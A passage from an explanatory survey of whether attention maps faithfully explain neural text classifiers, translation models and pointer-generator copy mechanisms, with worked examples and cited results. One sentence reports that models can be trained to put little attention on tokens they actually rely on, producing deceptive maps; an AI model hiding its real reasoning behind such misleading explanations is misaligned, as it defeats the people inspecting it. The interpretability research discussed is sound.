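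The diagnostic test has a similar limit. It shows that the weights contain information about which words matter for the task, since another model can benefit from them, but not that the LSTM used those words to reach its own prediction.

### Removing weights until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding test of attention. They ignored the encoder and tested only whether the weights correctly rank the vectors h_i by their effect on the decision. Their models sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics, and reviews from IMDb, Amazon and Yelp into five or ten classes. Some models attended to words, while others attended to whole sentences in their final attention layer.

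Serrano and Smith set one or more attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and reran the final layer. Removing only the highest weight nearly always moved the output further than removing a random one, which counts in favour of attention. But in the vast majority of cases the decision stayed the same, even in models that typically attended to ten sentences or fewer. Repetition may be part of the reason, since a question about sport can contain several sentences that would each identify the topic.

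They therefore removed weights one after another, from highest to lowest, until the decision flipped. If the ranking is good, a few removals should be enough. They compared this order with a random one and with one based on gradients, which here measure how strongly the decision responds to a small change in each weight. The attention order often beat the random order but usually lost to the gradient order. In every model with an encoder, the gradient order flipped the decision sooner in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. In models that attended to words, the decision often flipped only after they had removed the weights of a large fraction of several hundred words.

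Decisions flipped much sooner when the encoder combined each word only with its two neighbours on either side, and sooner still with no encoder. Without an encoder, the attention order was about as good as the gradient order or better. This agrees with what Jain and Wallace found when they replaced the LSTM with an encoder that kept words separate.

Wiegreffe and Pinter cite this study but don't answer its experiments. Their objection to artificial weights partly applies to it, because a trained model would rarely give a weight of exactly zero. But every ranking in the comparison went through the same procedure, so the artificial weights can't easily explain why ranking by attention did worse than ranking by gradients. The result also doesn't depend on the uniqueness argument. This study is harder to dismiss than the other sceptical one, at least for classifiers with recurrent encoders.

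### Why shuffling changes so little

Mohankumar and colleagues offered an explanation for the sceptics' results. If the vectors h_i are nearly the same, changing the attention weights barely changes their weighted average. Suppose two words have the vectors (1.0, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.0). Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give a context vector of (0.99, 0.91), and swapping the weights gives (0.91, 0.99), so the final layer receives almost the same input. If the vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1) instead, the swap changes the context vector from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9).

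To measure the similarity they used conicity, the average cosine between each vector and the mean of all the vectors in the text. It is 1 when all the vectors point the same way:

conicity = (1/n) Σ_i cos(h_i, mean of all h_j)

In ordinary LSTMs, conicity ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across 14 datasets, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors pointing in random directions. The LSTM's vectors are similar across the whole text, not just between neighbouring words.

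Their main remedy adds conicity to the quantity that training minimises, which pushes the vectors apart. A second version removes from each new vector the part parallel to the average of the earlier ones. With the first remedy, conicity fell by 71% to 93%. Accuracy changed little on most datasets, though it dropped from 63.1% to 58.2% on CNN question answering. Shuffling the weights now changed the output substantially, and decisions flipped after fewer removals. The share of attention on punctuation in Yelp reviews fell from 28.6% to 3.1%.

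Tutek and Šnajder traced the problem to training. A classifier gets no reward for keeping each h_i close to its own word, so the sentiment of the whole review can spread into every vector. Because the weights sum to 1 and the final layer is linear, its score for a text can be written as

score = Σ_i a_i (W h_i + b)

The expression in brackets is the score the model would give if all its attention were on word i. In the ordinary models, most words in a review would on their own give nearly the same prediction as the full text, so it makes little difference which of them gets the attention.

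They added a penalty for the distance between h_i and the vector of the original word. On IMDb, shuffling the attention weights lowered F1 by 13.4 points in the ordinary model and by 43.3 points in the model trained with the penalty. The penalty also lowered F1 before any shuffling, from 88.3 to 87.1. In preliminary tests with more LSTM layers, the ordinary model became less sensitive to its attention weights, and with three layers shuffling them lowered F1 by only 1.4 points.

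Both remedies produce a new model with more informative weights, so they can't show that a map from a model already trained in the ordinary way is reliable. The diagnosis also limits what the counterfactual experiments prove. When shuffling has no effect, the weight on "waste" may still accurately record how much of that vector went into the average. The map doesn't show that the vector contained much the same information as all the others.

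### Unique, causal or merely plausible

Part of the dispute is over the word "explanation". Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that some researchers use it for any plausible account of a decision, much as people give sensible reasons for their past actions without knowing what went on in their brains. Under that definition, it doesn't matter that other maps would give the same output, and the right test is to ask people whether the account is plausible. Jain and Wallace were asking about faithful explanations. The two papers disagree less about those than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that very different weights can support the same predictions in some tasks, and they warned researchers against looking to attention for the one true account of how a model links input to output.

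Attention may not give a plausible explanation either. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot, 2025) compared an LSTM model's attention with words that people had highlighted to explain why one sentence follows from another. The match was poor because much of the attention went to punctuation and words like "the". A simple rule that picked out words with similar meanings in the two sentences matched the human choices better.

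Researchers still disagree about whether an explanation must be unique. Wiegreffe and Pinter hold that attention provides *an* explanation, and that the existence of others doesn't make it false. Jain and Wallace accept that a prediction may have several good explanations, but think the model should then highlight them all. Requiring uniqueness seems too strict when a text repeats itself. If two sentences each identify a question as being about sport, moving the attention weight from one to the other doesn't change the prediction, yet the model may still have relied mainly on the first. The requirement is more reasonable when the weight can be moved to a word like "was", which no reader would accept as a reason for the prediction. The vector at "was" then probably carries content from other words, which would make a map labelled with the original words misleading.

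They also differ over what causal evidence an explanation needs. Jain and Wallace require that different attention would have led to a different output. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that this matters for a faithful account, but only if the different attention comes from a model that could produce it. Directly changing the attention weights shows how much the final layer depends on them, and training an adversary shows whether another model could make the same predictions with different attention. Neither test identifies which input word supplied the content of a highlighted vector.

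### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still cite both sides. Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022), in *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, a survey that now covers work up to 2025, treat the question as open. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons* (2025), a physics paper, mistakenly reports a consensus that attention maps give at least one explanation of how a model works. According to *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), the existence of alternative weights fundamentally undermines raw attention maps as causal explanations.

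Many researchers now use attention to form a hypothesis and another method to check it, which has brought the two camps closer together in practice. Kadem and Zheng (2026) recommend this explicitly in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. They regard attention as a partial signal to be confirmed by an intervention, such as switching off one of a model's attention components. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) adopts Wiegreffe and Pinter's position for a system that predicts which laws apply to a case, but also tests whether predictions change without the most-attended sentences. Others combine attention with gradients, which generally works better than attention alone, according to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026).

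Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, examined the question in four small language models that predict the next word, with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters. They started from the idea that articles, prepositions and punctuation help a model carry information across a sentence, so more attention to these tokens might improve its predictions. They added a bonus to the tokens' attention scores in every layer, which raised the attention on them by 16% to 24%. Two models showed no effect, a third showed signs of harm, and in the fourth the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

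Dangal and Shakya conclude that such words contribute through what their vectors contain, not how much attention they receive. The evidence for this is thin. They ran the two LLaMA models with only two random seeds each. They also confirmed the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens, but the expected benefits were missing at distances of 40 to 90. A uniform bonus could also help some parts of a model while disrupting others.

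### How far the results reach beyond classifiers

Jain and Wallace left translation and other text generation to future work, and Wiegreffe and Pinter tested only two-way classification. Serrano and Smith explain that their own method doesn't transfer easily to translation. A classifier with five labels often makes the same decision after many small changes, but in translation almost any change might alter the next word, so a changed word would be weak evidence of which weights mattered.

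Question answering is the closest task to copying in these studies, since the answer is usually a word or phrase in the passage. Mohankumar and colleagues found that on this task even an ordinary LSTM changed its answer soon after they began removing the highest attention weights. The model tended to attend to the answer itself and could not give it once the answer's vector was removed. Yet conicity in these models was between 0.43 and 0.56, which overlaps with the range for the classifiers. Similar vectors are therefore not enough to make attention weights interchangeable. It also matters whether the task depends on the general meaning of a text, which many of the vectors can carry, or on one particular word.

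## The case that the answer depends on task and architecture

Vashishth and colleagues tried to reconcile the two camps by looking at what a model uses its attention weights for. They argue that the weights explain little in a model that classifies a single text, but do reflect the model's reasoning when it compares two texts or generates a new one. None of their models could copy, but their view is easiest to defend for copying, because the attention weights in a copy mechanism are part of the output probability.

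### Attention as a gate

In a typical single-text classifier, the score of word i is

e_i = v · tanh(W h_i + b)

The values of v, W and b are fixed after training, so a word's score depends only on its own vector h_i. Vashishth and colleagues compare this to a gate, which multiplies an input by a number computed from that same input to control how much of it passes through. In a model that compares two texts, a word's score also depends on the other text. In a translation model, it also depends on the decoder's state, so the same word can have a high weight at one step and a low weight at the next.

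The comparison between attention weights and a gate is loose, because the softmax makes words compete for weight, while an ordinary gate treats each input separately. A gate that blocks a word also affects the prediction, so the weights could help explain the prediction even if they act as a gate. The argument therefore rests mainly on experiments.

Vashishth and colleagues trained recurrent models for all three kinds of task and altered the attention weights in three ways. They made the weights equal during both training and testing, made them equal only at test time, or shuffled them only at test time. The table gives some of the results, as percentage accuracy for the first four datasets and as BLEU for the two translation datasets.

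| Dataset | Task | Learned weights | Equal in training and testing | Equal in testing only | Shuffled in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Classify a review | 90.7 | 89.9 | 84.4 | 85.6 |
| AG News | Classify a news item | 96.4 | 96.3 | 95.7 | 95.5 |
| SNLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | 75.7 | 33.9 | 32.8 | 34.7 |
| CNN | Answer a question about an article | 63.4 | 32.6 | 7.5 | 8.6 |
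| Multi30k | Translate | 31.3 | 20.9 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| News Commentary | Translate | 12.6 | 3.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

When all attention weights were equal in both training and testing, the models lost on average 49.5% of their score on two-text tasks and 51.2% in translation. The loss on single-text tasks was tiny. The paper's text gives it as 0.1%, although the figures in its table average about 0.6%.

With equal weights, accuracy on SNLI is 33.9%, which is no better than guessing among the three possible answers. This happens because the model's classifier receives only a weighted average of the first sentence's vectors, and the second sentence can affect the answer only by changing the weights. Equal weights therefore leave the classifier with no information about the second sentence. The experiment shows that this model can't work without its attention weights, but it doesn't show that the highlighted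 words are the reasons for its answer. The translation results don't have this problem, because equal weights still give the decoder an average of the whole source sentence.

Vashishth and colleagues also asked annotators whether the three words with the highest weights were relevant to the model's prediction. The annotators saw 100 examples with the original weights mixed with 100 whose weights had been shuffled. They judged the top words under the original weights relevant in 84% of IMDb reviews and 98.5% of examples from bAbI, a question-answering dataset. Shuffling the weights lowered the model's accuracy only from 91% to 84% on IMDb, but from 98% to 24% on bAbI. The IMDb maps were therefore plausible even though the predictions barely depended on the weights.

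The answer depends on how the model computes its attention weights and what it does with them, not simply on the task. When Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the attention weights inside BERT, a pretrained transformer, performance dropped substantially even in single-text classification. In a transformer, each token's weights depend on how it compares with the other tokens, so the description of attention as a gate no longer fits.

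### Why copying is a special case

Suppose the copy gate is fully open, so that g = 1, and nothing else about the step changes. The vocabulary route then contributes nothing, and the mixture formula becomes

P(w) = sum of a_i over the cells i that hold w

Replacing the weights a_i with counterfactual weights a′_i keeps every word's probability the same only if, for each word w, the new weights on the cells holding w have the same sum as the old ones. Weight can therefore move between two cells that both contain "21", but any net movement from "21" to "1978" changes the output probabilities. If all the cells hold different words, only one set of weights can produce a given set of probabilities.

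Three cells from the footballer's row are enough to show this:

| Weights | Season (1978) | Goals (21) | Age (21) | P(1978) | P(21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Goals and age swapped | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Season and goals swapped | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Weight more spread out | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Swapping goals and age doesn't change either probability. Swapping season and goals makes the program print "1978" instead of "21". In the last row, the season cell has the highest weight, but the program still prints "21" because the two cells containing that value have a larger combined weight. Someone who looked only at the darkest square of the map would therefore predict the wrong output. This can happen only when a value occurs more than once.

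At least one model, the Attention Sum Reader, works in exactly this way. It answers questions whose answer is a single word in a document. According to *Embracing data abundance* (2016), it adds up the attention on all occurrences of each word and picks the word with the highest total. *Text Understanding with the Attention Sum Reader Network* (2016) gives an example of why this can be better than using a context vector. If January and March are equally good answers, a model that averages their vectors may get a result closest to the vector for February and give that as its answer.

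The same example shows why many attention maps can produce the same context vector. If January, February and March have the one-number vectors 1, 2 and 3, putting half the weight on January and half on March produces an average of 2, and so does putting all the weight on February. A later layer that receives only the average therefore receives the same input from both maps. If the model copies, however, the first map gives January and March a probability of 0.5 each, and the second gives February a probability of 1.

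*On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) describes how, in a transformer, infinitely many sets of attention weights can give the same output once the input has more tokens than the attention head's vectors have dimensions. The differences between these sets cancel out when the head averages the vectors. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) found that most of the attention on a separator token in BERT had no effect on the output for this reason. Researchers can subtract the part of the weights that has no effect, but the remaining weights are no longer a set of probabilities. A fully open copy gate avoids the problem because the model adds up the weights for each word instead of averaging vectors.

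### Where the derivation stops holding

A gate is rarely fully open. Suppose g is 0.3 and the vocabulary route gives "21" a probability of 0.5 and "1978" a probability of 0. With the original weights in the table, the probability of "21" is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.59. After the swap of season and goals, it is 0.47, and the probability of "1978" is 0.18. The swap changes the probabilities, as it must whenever g is above zero, but the program still prints "21". As the gate closes further, the weights can change more without changing the printed word.

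Changing the weights while keeping everything else at the step fixed is also unrealistic. In the summariser of See and colleagues, the gate depends on the context vector, which depends on the weights. The goals and age cells both hold "21" but have different vectors because their headers differ. If full attention on the goals cell gave a gate of 0.9 and full attention on the age cell gave a gate of 0.3, moving the weight from goals to age would cut the copy route's contribution to the probability of "21" from 0.9 to 0.3. A change in the gate can also offset a change in the weights, leaving the contribution the same. For example, a weight of 0.6 with a gate of 0.8 and a weight of 0.5 with a gate of 0.96 both contribute 0.48.

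The weights at one step can influence later steps as well. The context vector usually feeds into the decoder's next state. Some copy models also keep a coverage vector, which *A Survey of Natural Language Generation* (2021) defines as the sum of all earlier attention weights:

coverage of cell i at step t = a_i at step 0 + … + a_i at step t − 1

The model uses this total when it computes the next scores, and training penalises attention to cells that already have a high total. Suppose the model writes "21 goals" while attending to the age cell. The word is right, but the age cell now has a higher total, which may make the model less likely to write "at the age of 21" later. Two maps that are equivalent at one step may therefore lead to different sentences.

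The derivation covers only the last stage of the calculation. At that stage, it answers the uniqueness argument from the classifier debate, because no other map explains the same probabilities equally well when the gate is open and the values differ.

### Counterfactual attention in translation

Translation is a harder test for the third view. A translation model generates text, so its attention weights should be informative by the reasoning of Vashishth and colleagues, but the derivation for copying doesn't apply to those weights.

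Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, trained a German-to-English LSTM model and looked for attention weights that conflicted with the model's own but left its output unchanged. In one sentence, the model attended mostly to "verfügbar" when it produced "accessible". They removed all the attention from that word and gave the most to "alle" ("everyone"), and the model still produced "accessible".

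They repeated this for 139,465 output tokens, altering the weights for one token at a time so that a change couldn't affect later words. They reported results for function words, such as "the" and "is", separately from those for content words. Three of their seven alterations create a counterfactual map in which the weight that was originally highest no longer stands out. The other four test how much of the attention the model needs.

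| Alteration | What it does | Function words unchanged | Content words unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random permutation | Shuffles the weights so that another position has the highest | 33% | 6% |
| Uniform | Makes all weights equal | 53% | 11% |
| Zero out the maximum | Removes the highest weight and rescales the rest | 52% | 15% |
| Any of these three | Counts a word if at least one alteration left it unchanged | 68% | 21% |
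| Zero out everything | Sets all weights to zero | 9% | 0% |
| Last encoder state | Uses only the encoder's final vector | 20% | 2% |
| Only the maximum | Gives all the weight to the top position | 71% | 83% |
| Keep the maximum | Keeps the highest weight and makes the others equal | 86% | 86% |

Moradi and colleagues concluded that attention can't reliably explain a translation model's output. They also note that 68% and 21% are minimum figures, since other alterations might have preserved more words.

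The difference between function words and content words supports a more limited conclusion. A decoder can often predict a function word from the words it has already generated, so it needs little from any particular source position. It still needs some information from the source, since commas were the only function words it produced with all attention weights set to zero. Content words depend much more on the right position. The model still produced 83% of them when it could use only the most-attended position, but only 15% when that position was removed. For most content words, then, the most-attended position was close to both sufficient and necessary. The paper's opening example, the content word "accessible", is an exception.

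The model kept some content words more often than others. It still wrote "bit" in 88% of cases, "course" in 87% and "thank" in 83%, probably because phrases such as "a little bit" and "of course" make them easy to predict. It also ended the sentence at the same point in 94% of cases. Moradi and colleagues therefore advise against using attention maps to find out why a translation stopped too early.

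Names and numbers, the words copy mechanisms are designed to handle, are hard to guess from the preceding text. They would probably behave like the more dependent content words, but this experiment didn't analyze them separately, and Moradi and colleagues left copy mechanisms to future work. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to altered weights in classifiers also applies here, because the model itself might never produce such weights.

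### When attention regulates how much of the source gets through

In *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021) found that a German-to-English transformer's attention weights often fell on the end-of-sentence marker or the final full stop, which have nothing to do with the word being translated. In the layer with the best alignments, three kinds of error that mostly involved these tokens made up 60.6% of alignment errors.

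In a transformer, the attention component transforms each of the encoder's vectors into a "value" vector, takes a weighted average of these, and adds the result to the decoder's own representation. The end marker's value vector had a length of almost zero, so a high weight on the marker added almost nothing from the source, and the decoder relied on the words it had already generated. In one example, the model put a high weight on the end marker when generating "gentlemen", which it could predict from "ladies". Across five training runs, the model sometimes used the full stop this way instead of the end marker.

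Attention here works partly as a gate, even though the task is generation, so the distinction Vashishth and colleagues drew between tasks is less sharp. A map that is useless as a word alignment can still be informative, because dark squares on the end marker indicate steps where the source mattered little. Ferrando and Costa-jussà consider attention well suited to interpreting translation models for this reason.

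When the copy gate is open, a model can't place unneeded attention on the end marker, because any weight there would become a probability of copying the marker. It can close the gate instead. But a model that uses the same attention weights to read the input and to copy from it could still attend to an irrelevant cell while it generates from the vocabulary.

### Training a model to depend on its attention

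In a second paper, Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, turned their test into a measure. They applied the same three counterfactual alterations, this time shuffling the weights several times, and defined faithfulness as the share of output words that change under every test:

F = words that change / all words

An ordinary German-to-English model scored 76% for content words and 32% for function words. A Czech-to-English model scored 78% and 33%.

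They then trained the models to be more faithful. For each output word, they computed the probability that the model would give the same word with altered attention, and added a term to the training objective that penalizes this probability. Training with this term from the start went badly, so they first trained an ordinary model and then continued with the new objective. Faithfulness for German-to-English rose to 89% for content words and 86% for function words. Translations also improved slightly, by 0.4 BLEU from German and 0.7 from Czech.

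The breakdown by part of speech is the most relevant to copying. In the ordinary German-to-English model, numbers scored 84%, higher than any other category, while nouns scored 63% and punctuation 19%. The new training raised the score for numbers only to 86%. The ordinary model had no copy mechanism and had to produce numbers from its vocabulary, but it still depended heavily on where it attended when it wrote them.

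Moradi and colleagues also tested whether sharper maps are more faithful. Training a model to concentrate its attention on fewer words made its maps much sharper, but faithfulness didn't improve in German and fell from 78% to 73% for content words in Czech. The models trained for faithfulness had slightly more spread-out attention than the ordinary ones. A map with a single dark square in each row is easier to read, but the square is no sign that the model depends on the word it marks.

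The measure counts how often words change but doesn't test whether the highlighted position supplied the right content, so a model might score well by learning to respond badly to any unusual weights. Some of the improvement may come from this, because the new objective rewards nearly the same behaviour that the measure counts.

Training can also make attention maps less trustworthy. Pruthi et al. (2020) showed that developers can train models to assign little attention to tokens they rely on.

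### Testing maps by teaching another model

Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (*Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, 2026) compared attention with seven other attribution methods, all of which score how much each source token matters for each output token. They reasoned that if a map of these scores captures how a translation model connects source and output, it should help a second model learn to translate.

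The researchers inserted attention maps from a trained "teacher" into the attention scores of a new "student" transformer, which learned from 220,000 sentence pairs. They combined the map and scores in four ways, including multiplying them and replacing the scores with the map. The table shows the student's German-to-English BLEU scores with maps from each of two teachers, Marian-MT and the much larger mBART, inserted into its encoder.

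| Source of the map | Marian-MT, multiplied | Marian-MT, replaced | mBART, multiplied | mBART, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 25.8 | 25.8 | 26.1 | 26.1 |
| Attention | 45.8 | 40.2 | 39.0 | 24.7 |
| Value zeroing | 45.8 | 41.9 | 51.4 | 41.4 |
| Gradient × activation, last encoder layer | 37.7 | 35.4 | 32.2 | 29.0 |
| GradientSHAP | 29.1 | 26.7 | 24.9 | 23.9 |

Value zeroing is an intervention that sets one token's value vector to zero and measures how much another token's representation changes. With Marian-MT as the teacher, attention did about as well as this more direct test and better than all the gradient methods. Random maps lowered the multiplied score to 23.0, and roughly diagonal maps lowered it to 21.6, so the gains came from the content of the maps.

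These translation scores are unusual because the student received the teacher's maps during testing as well as training. The teacher computed each map from both the source sentence and the correct translation, so the map could contain hints about the answer. Nourbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the maps as a memory from which the student can reconstruct the translation. They use the scores only to compare methods.

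A second version comes closer to testing faithfulness, because the student had to reproduce the teacher's own translation, including its mistakes. Attention maps from Marian-MT raised the match from 54.6 to 75.4 BLEU in German, and from 53.4 to 82.9 in French. Attention and value zeroing again performed best.

Attention may have had an advantage because the student is itself a transformer. Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained another transformer to reproduce the maps and measured how often it recovered the three highest-scoring source tokens. With Marian-MT maps, the correlation between this recovery rate and the student's BLEU score was between 0.88 and 0.97. A map may therefore help the student because a transformer can easily imitate it, whether or not it represents the teacher most faithfully.

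A further doubt is that inserting attention maps into the cross-attention lowered the score in all three language pairs. A map from source to output words should fit most naturally there, because that is where the decoder attends to the source. Replacing the student's cross-attention with the maps cut the Arabic-to-English score from 40.7 to 13.7. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suspect that the fixed map misleads the student as soon as its translation departs from the reference.

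The mBART results show that the usefulness of an attention map depends heavily on the individual model. Averaged over all layers and heads, mBART's attention was concentrated on the last source token whatever the output word was. When these maps replaced the student's own scores, the student did worse from German than it did with no map. The maps helped from French and Arabic, but much less than the value-zeroing maps did. Multiplying the student's scores by the maps worked much better, probably because the student could then use the small differences among the remaining weights. Marian-MT and mBART are both transformers and performed the same task, but a reader looking for the darkest square would have learned far less from mBART's map.

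## Did the highlighted cell supply the word?

When the copy gate is fully open and every cell holds a different value, the attention weights in a copy model are the probabilities of the next word. The darkest cell then holds the most likely word and is its only source. In practice, the gate is often partly closed and tables often repeat values. The model computes all the numbers needed to check whether the highlighted cell supplied the word, but the usual map plots only some of them.

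### A dark square behind a closed gate

At step 2 of the map that Bao and colleagues published, the cell "ned kelly" has a high weight, yet the model writes "acted". The map gives shades instead of numbers, so suppose that the weight is 0.8, the copy gate g is 0.1, and the vocabulary distribution gives "acted" a probability of 0.6. If "ned kelly" is missing from the vocabulary, then

P(ned kelly) = 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08

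P(acted) = 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54

The word in the darkest cell is less than a sixth as probable as the word the model prints. With the same attention weight and vocabulary distribution, the model would print "ned kelly" only if the gate rose above 0.43.

Bao and colleagues call the plotted weights copy probabilities, but the map leaves out the gate, so the label is correct only if the model copies at that step. They discuss the gate and cite step 2 as a sign that it has learned when to generate. But readers have to infer from the printed word whether it came from the vocabulary. They can do this for "acted", which no cell contains, but not for a word that is in both the table and the vocabulary.

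The high weight at step 2 may still mean that the model used the cell without copying it. The model also uses the weights to build the context vector, so the name of a film role may have helped it choose "acted".

### Repeated values

As in the footballer's row, the weights of cells that hold the same word are added together. When the gate is open, two "2003" cells at 0.3 each therefore total 0.6 and outweigh a different word in the darkest cell at 0.4.

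*May the Force Be with Your Copy Mechanism* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) compared nine earlier copy models and found that six add up the weights of repeated words and three don't. In a model that doesn't, each "2003" cell counts separately, with a weight of 0.3, and the model copies the word with the darkest cell. The published formula of Bao and colleagues gives each word a single column and doesn't specify what happens when two columns hold the same value. Two models with the same map could therefore copy different words.

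If a model adds the attention weights for each occurrence of a word, the copied word may have no single source. The two "2003" cells each supplied half of the copied probability. See and colleagues often observed such sharing in their summariser.

*To Point or Not to Point* (Wilber, Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021), a study of that summariser, includes an example of how this arises, in an article about the footballer Raheem Sterling. Two of the article's sentences contain "has managed just six goals this season", one with "the england international" as its subject and the other with "raheem sterling". The model's summary uses the phrase twice, once with each subject. The subjects suggest which sentence the model was following each time, but either sentence could have supplied "managed" or "goals".

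Wilber and colleagues found that words like "has", "managed" and "sterling", which occur several times in the article, tended to have both an uncertain copy distribution and a less open gate. They suggest that the vocabulary route may act as a tie-breaker when the model could continue copying from more than one place.

Repeated values are a bigger problem in tables than in news because the footballer's two 21s mean different things, whereas both sentences about Sterling mean the same thing. A reader could tell from the map that the model copied the wrong 21, but only by looking at the weights on both cells.

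### When both routes propose the same word

Many words are in the vocabulary and in the table at once. The model then adds the contributions of the two routes, and the copy route's share of the word's probability is

copy share of w = g · S(w) / [g · S(w) + (1 − g) · P_vocab(w)]

where S(w) is the sum of the attention weights on all the cells that hold w. The formula works for whichever word the program prints, even if it was not the most probable one at that step.

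The year in the sentence about Ned Kelly is a word of this kind, since the version of the model without copying also printed "2003". Suppose the cell holding "2003" has a weight of 0.9, the gate is 0.2, and the vocabulary distribution gives "2003" a probability of 0.675. The copy route contributes 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and the vocabulary route 0.8 × 0.675 = 0.54, so the copy share is 0.18 / 0.72, or 25%. The map would show a nearly black square at "2003", although three quarters of the probability came from the vocabulary. With a gate of 0.8 and the same map, the copy share would be 84%.

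The share is only a fraction of a probability, because the model never chooses between copying "2003" and generating it. It adds the probabilities of the two. Choi and colleagues make the same point about their own results, saying they couldn't determine exactly which words the model had copied.

The copy share also can't be used to tell whether the word depended on copying. In the example, the model would have printed "2003" even with the gate closed. Now suppose the gate is again 0.2, the "2003" cell has a weight of 0.6, and the vocabulary distribution gives 0.45 to "2003" and 0.50 to "2004". The total for "2003" is 0.12 + 0.36 = 0.48, which beats 0.40 for "2004". The copy share is still 25%, but without copying the model would have printed "2004", the wrong year.

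In *Pointer-Generator Networks for Low-Resource Machine Translation*, Bafna, Koehn and Yarowsky (2024) describe a model that reproduced its input mainly through the vocabulary route. They added a copy gate to a transformer translation model, hoping it would help with closely related languages, which share many words. In a side experiment, they trained the model to reproduce Hindi sentences, so it could have copied every token. It learned the task well, scoring 74 on a version of BLEU for word fragments, but it hardly used the copy mechanism. Even a perfectly diagonal attention map would therefore not have been a record of copying in this model.

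Bafna and colleagues warn that the task is unusual because, when every output token is the same as in the input, the model has no reason to learn when to copy and when to generate. Their model also differs from older ones, as most recent systems do, by writing in word fragments, here from a list of 16,000. Fragments can spell out many names that a list of whole words would leave out. For models of this kind, that makes it much harder to argue that a rare name must have come from its cell because the vocabulary route can't produce it.

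The gate alone can also mislead. In the real translation models, Bafna and colleagues found that the gate was fairly open for shared fragments, numerals and proper nouns, as they had hoped, but also for some seemingly random words. One was the Catalan "vull", translating the Spanish "quiero" (both mean "I want"). If a word doesn't occur in the source sentence, S(w) and the copy share are both zero, however open the gate is.

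A nearly closed gate can be just as misleading, because the copy route divides its probability among a few dozen source tokens, while the vocabulary route divides its probability among thousands of entries. Suppose the gate is 0.05, one source token has a weight of 0.9, and a flat vocabulary distribution gives that token 0.01 and no other token more than 0.04. The copy route contributes 0.045 and the vocabulary route 0.0095, so the model prints the token, and 83% of the token's probability comes from the copy route. For this reason, Bafna and colleagues are reluctant to interpret absolute values of the gate.

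### What the gate does in trained summarisers

How much these misreadings matter depends on the gate's usual value. The best measurements come from the summariser of See and colleagues, who reported averages for their own model. Wilber and colleagues later analysed the released version on the same collection of CNN and Daily Mail articles. They also used the same code to train a second model on XSum, a dataset in which the summary is the first sentence of a news article and the model sees only the rest. Both teams report p_gen, which is 1 − g.

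| Measurement | Mean p_gen | Mean copy gate g |
|---|---|---|
| See and colleagues, CNN/Daily Mail, early in training | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| See and colleagues, CNN/Daily Mail, end of training | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| See and colleagues, CNN/Daily Mail, test | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Wilber and colleagues, CNN/Daily Mail, test | 0.204 | 0.796 |
| Wilber and colleagues, XSum, test | 0.828 | 0.172 |

See and colleagues think the gap between training and testing arises because the model receives the human-written summary word by word during training, but only its own output during testing. When writing freely, it copied whole article sentences 35% of the time, compared with 1.3% in the human summaries. *Improving generation quality of pointer networks via guided attention* (2019) also reports that such networks copy from the article most of the time. The gate may therefore be much less open to copying in maps made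 by forcing a model to reproduce a reference text than in maps made while it writes freely.

Knowing the type of model is not enough to interpret its attention map, because the training data can shift the gate toward either copying or generating. In Wilber and colleagues' tests, the model trained on CNN/Daily Mail mostly copied, so reading its map as a record of copying is a reasonable first guess. The same architecture trained on XSum mostly generated, so that guess would usually be wrong.

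#### Can a reader guess the gate from the map?

Wilber and colleagues' data can be used to check whether a reader without access to the gate can infer copying from a sharp row, with one dark square, and generation from a diffuse one. They measured each route's uncertainty by its entropy, which is low when one word has nearly all the probability and high when many words share it.

| Correlation of p_gen with | CNN/Daily Mail | XSum |
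|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the vocabulary distribution | −0.47 | −0.55 |
| Entropy of the copy distribution | 0.12 | 0.54 |

The signs are what one would expect if the model relies more on whichever route is more certain. On XSum, diffuse attention tends to go with generation. On CNN/Daily Mail the relationship is very weak, and Bafna and colleagues found none in their translation models. The sharpness of a row is therefore a poor guide to the gate unless someone has tested the relationship on that model.

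Part of speech is a better guide, at least on CNN/Daily Mail, where it alone explained 59% of the variation in p_gen. Currency symbols, proper nouns and numbers were associated with copying, which supports trusting the map for the words that copy mechanisms were built to handle. On XSum, part of speech explained only 23% of the variation, although the model was still more likely to copy proper nouns.

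#### Full stops and phrases copied through the vocabulary

On CNN/Daily Mail, however, the model relied mostly on generation for the punctuation that ends sentences. The mean p_gen for these marks was 0.915, and they made up 92.1% of all tokens with a p_gen above 0.95. They are 5% of the tokens but account for 22.1% of the total p_gen. The mean for the remaining tokens is about 0.17, so the model gives copying even more weight for ordinary words than the overall mean suggests.

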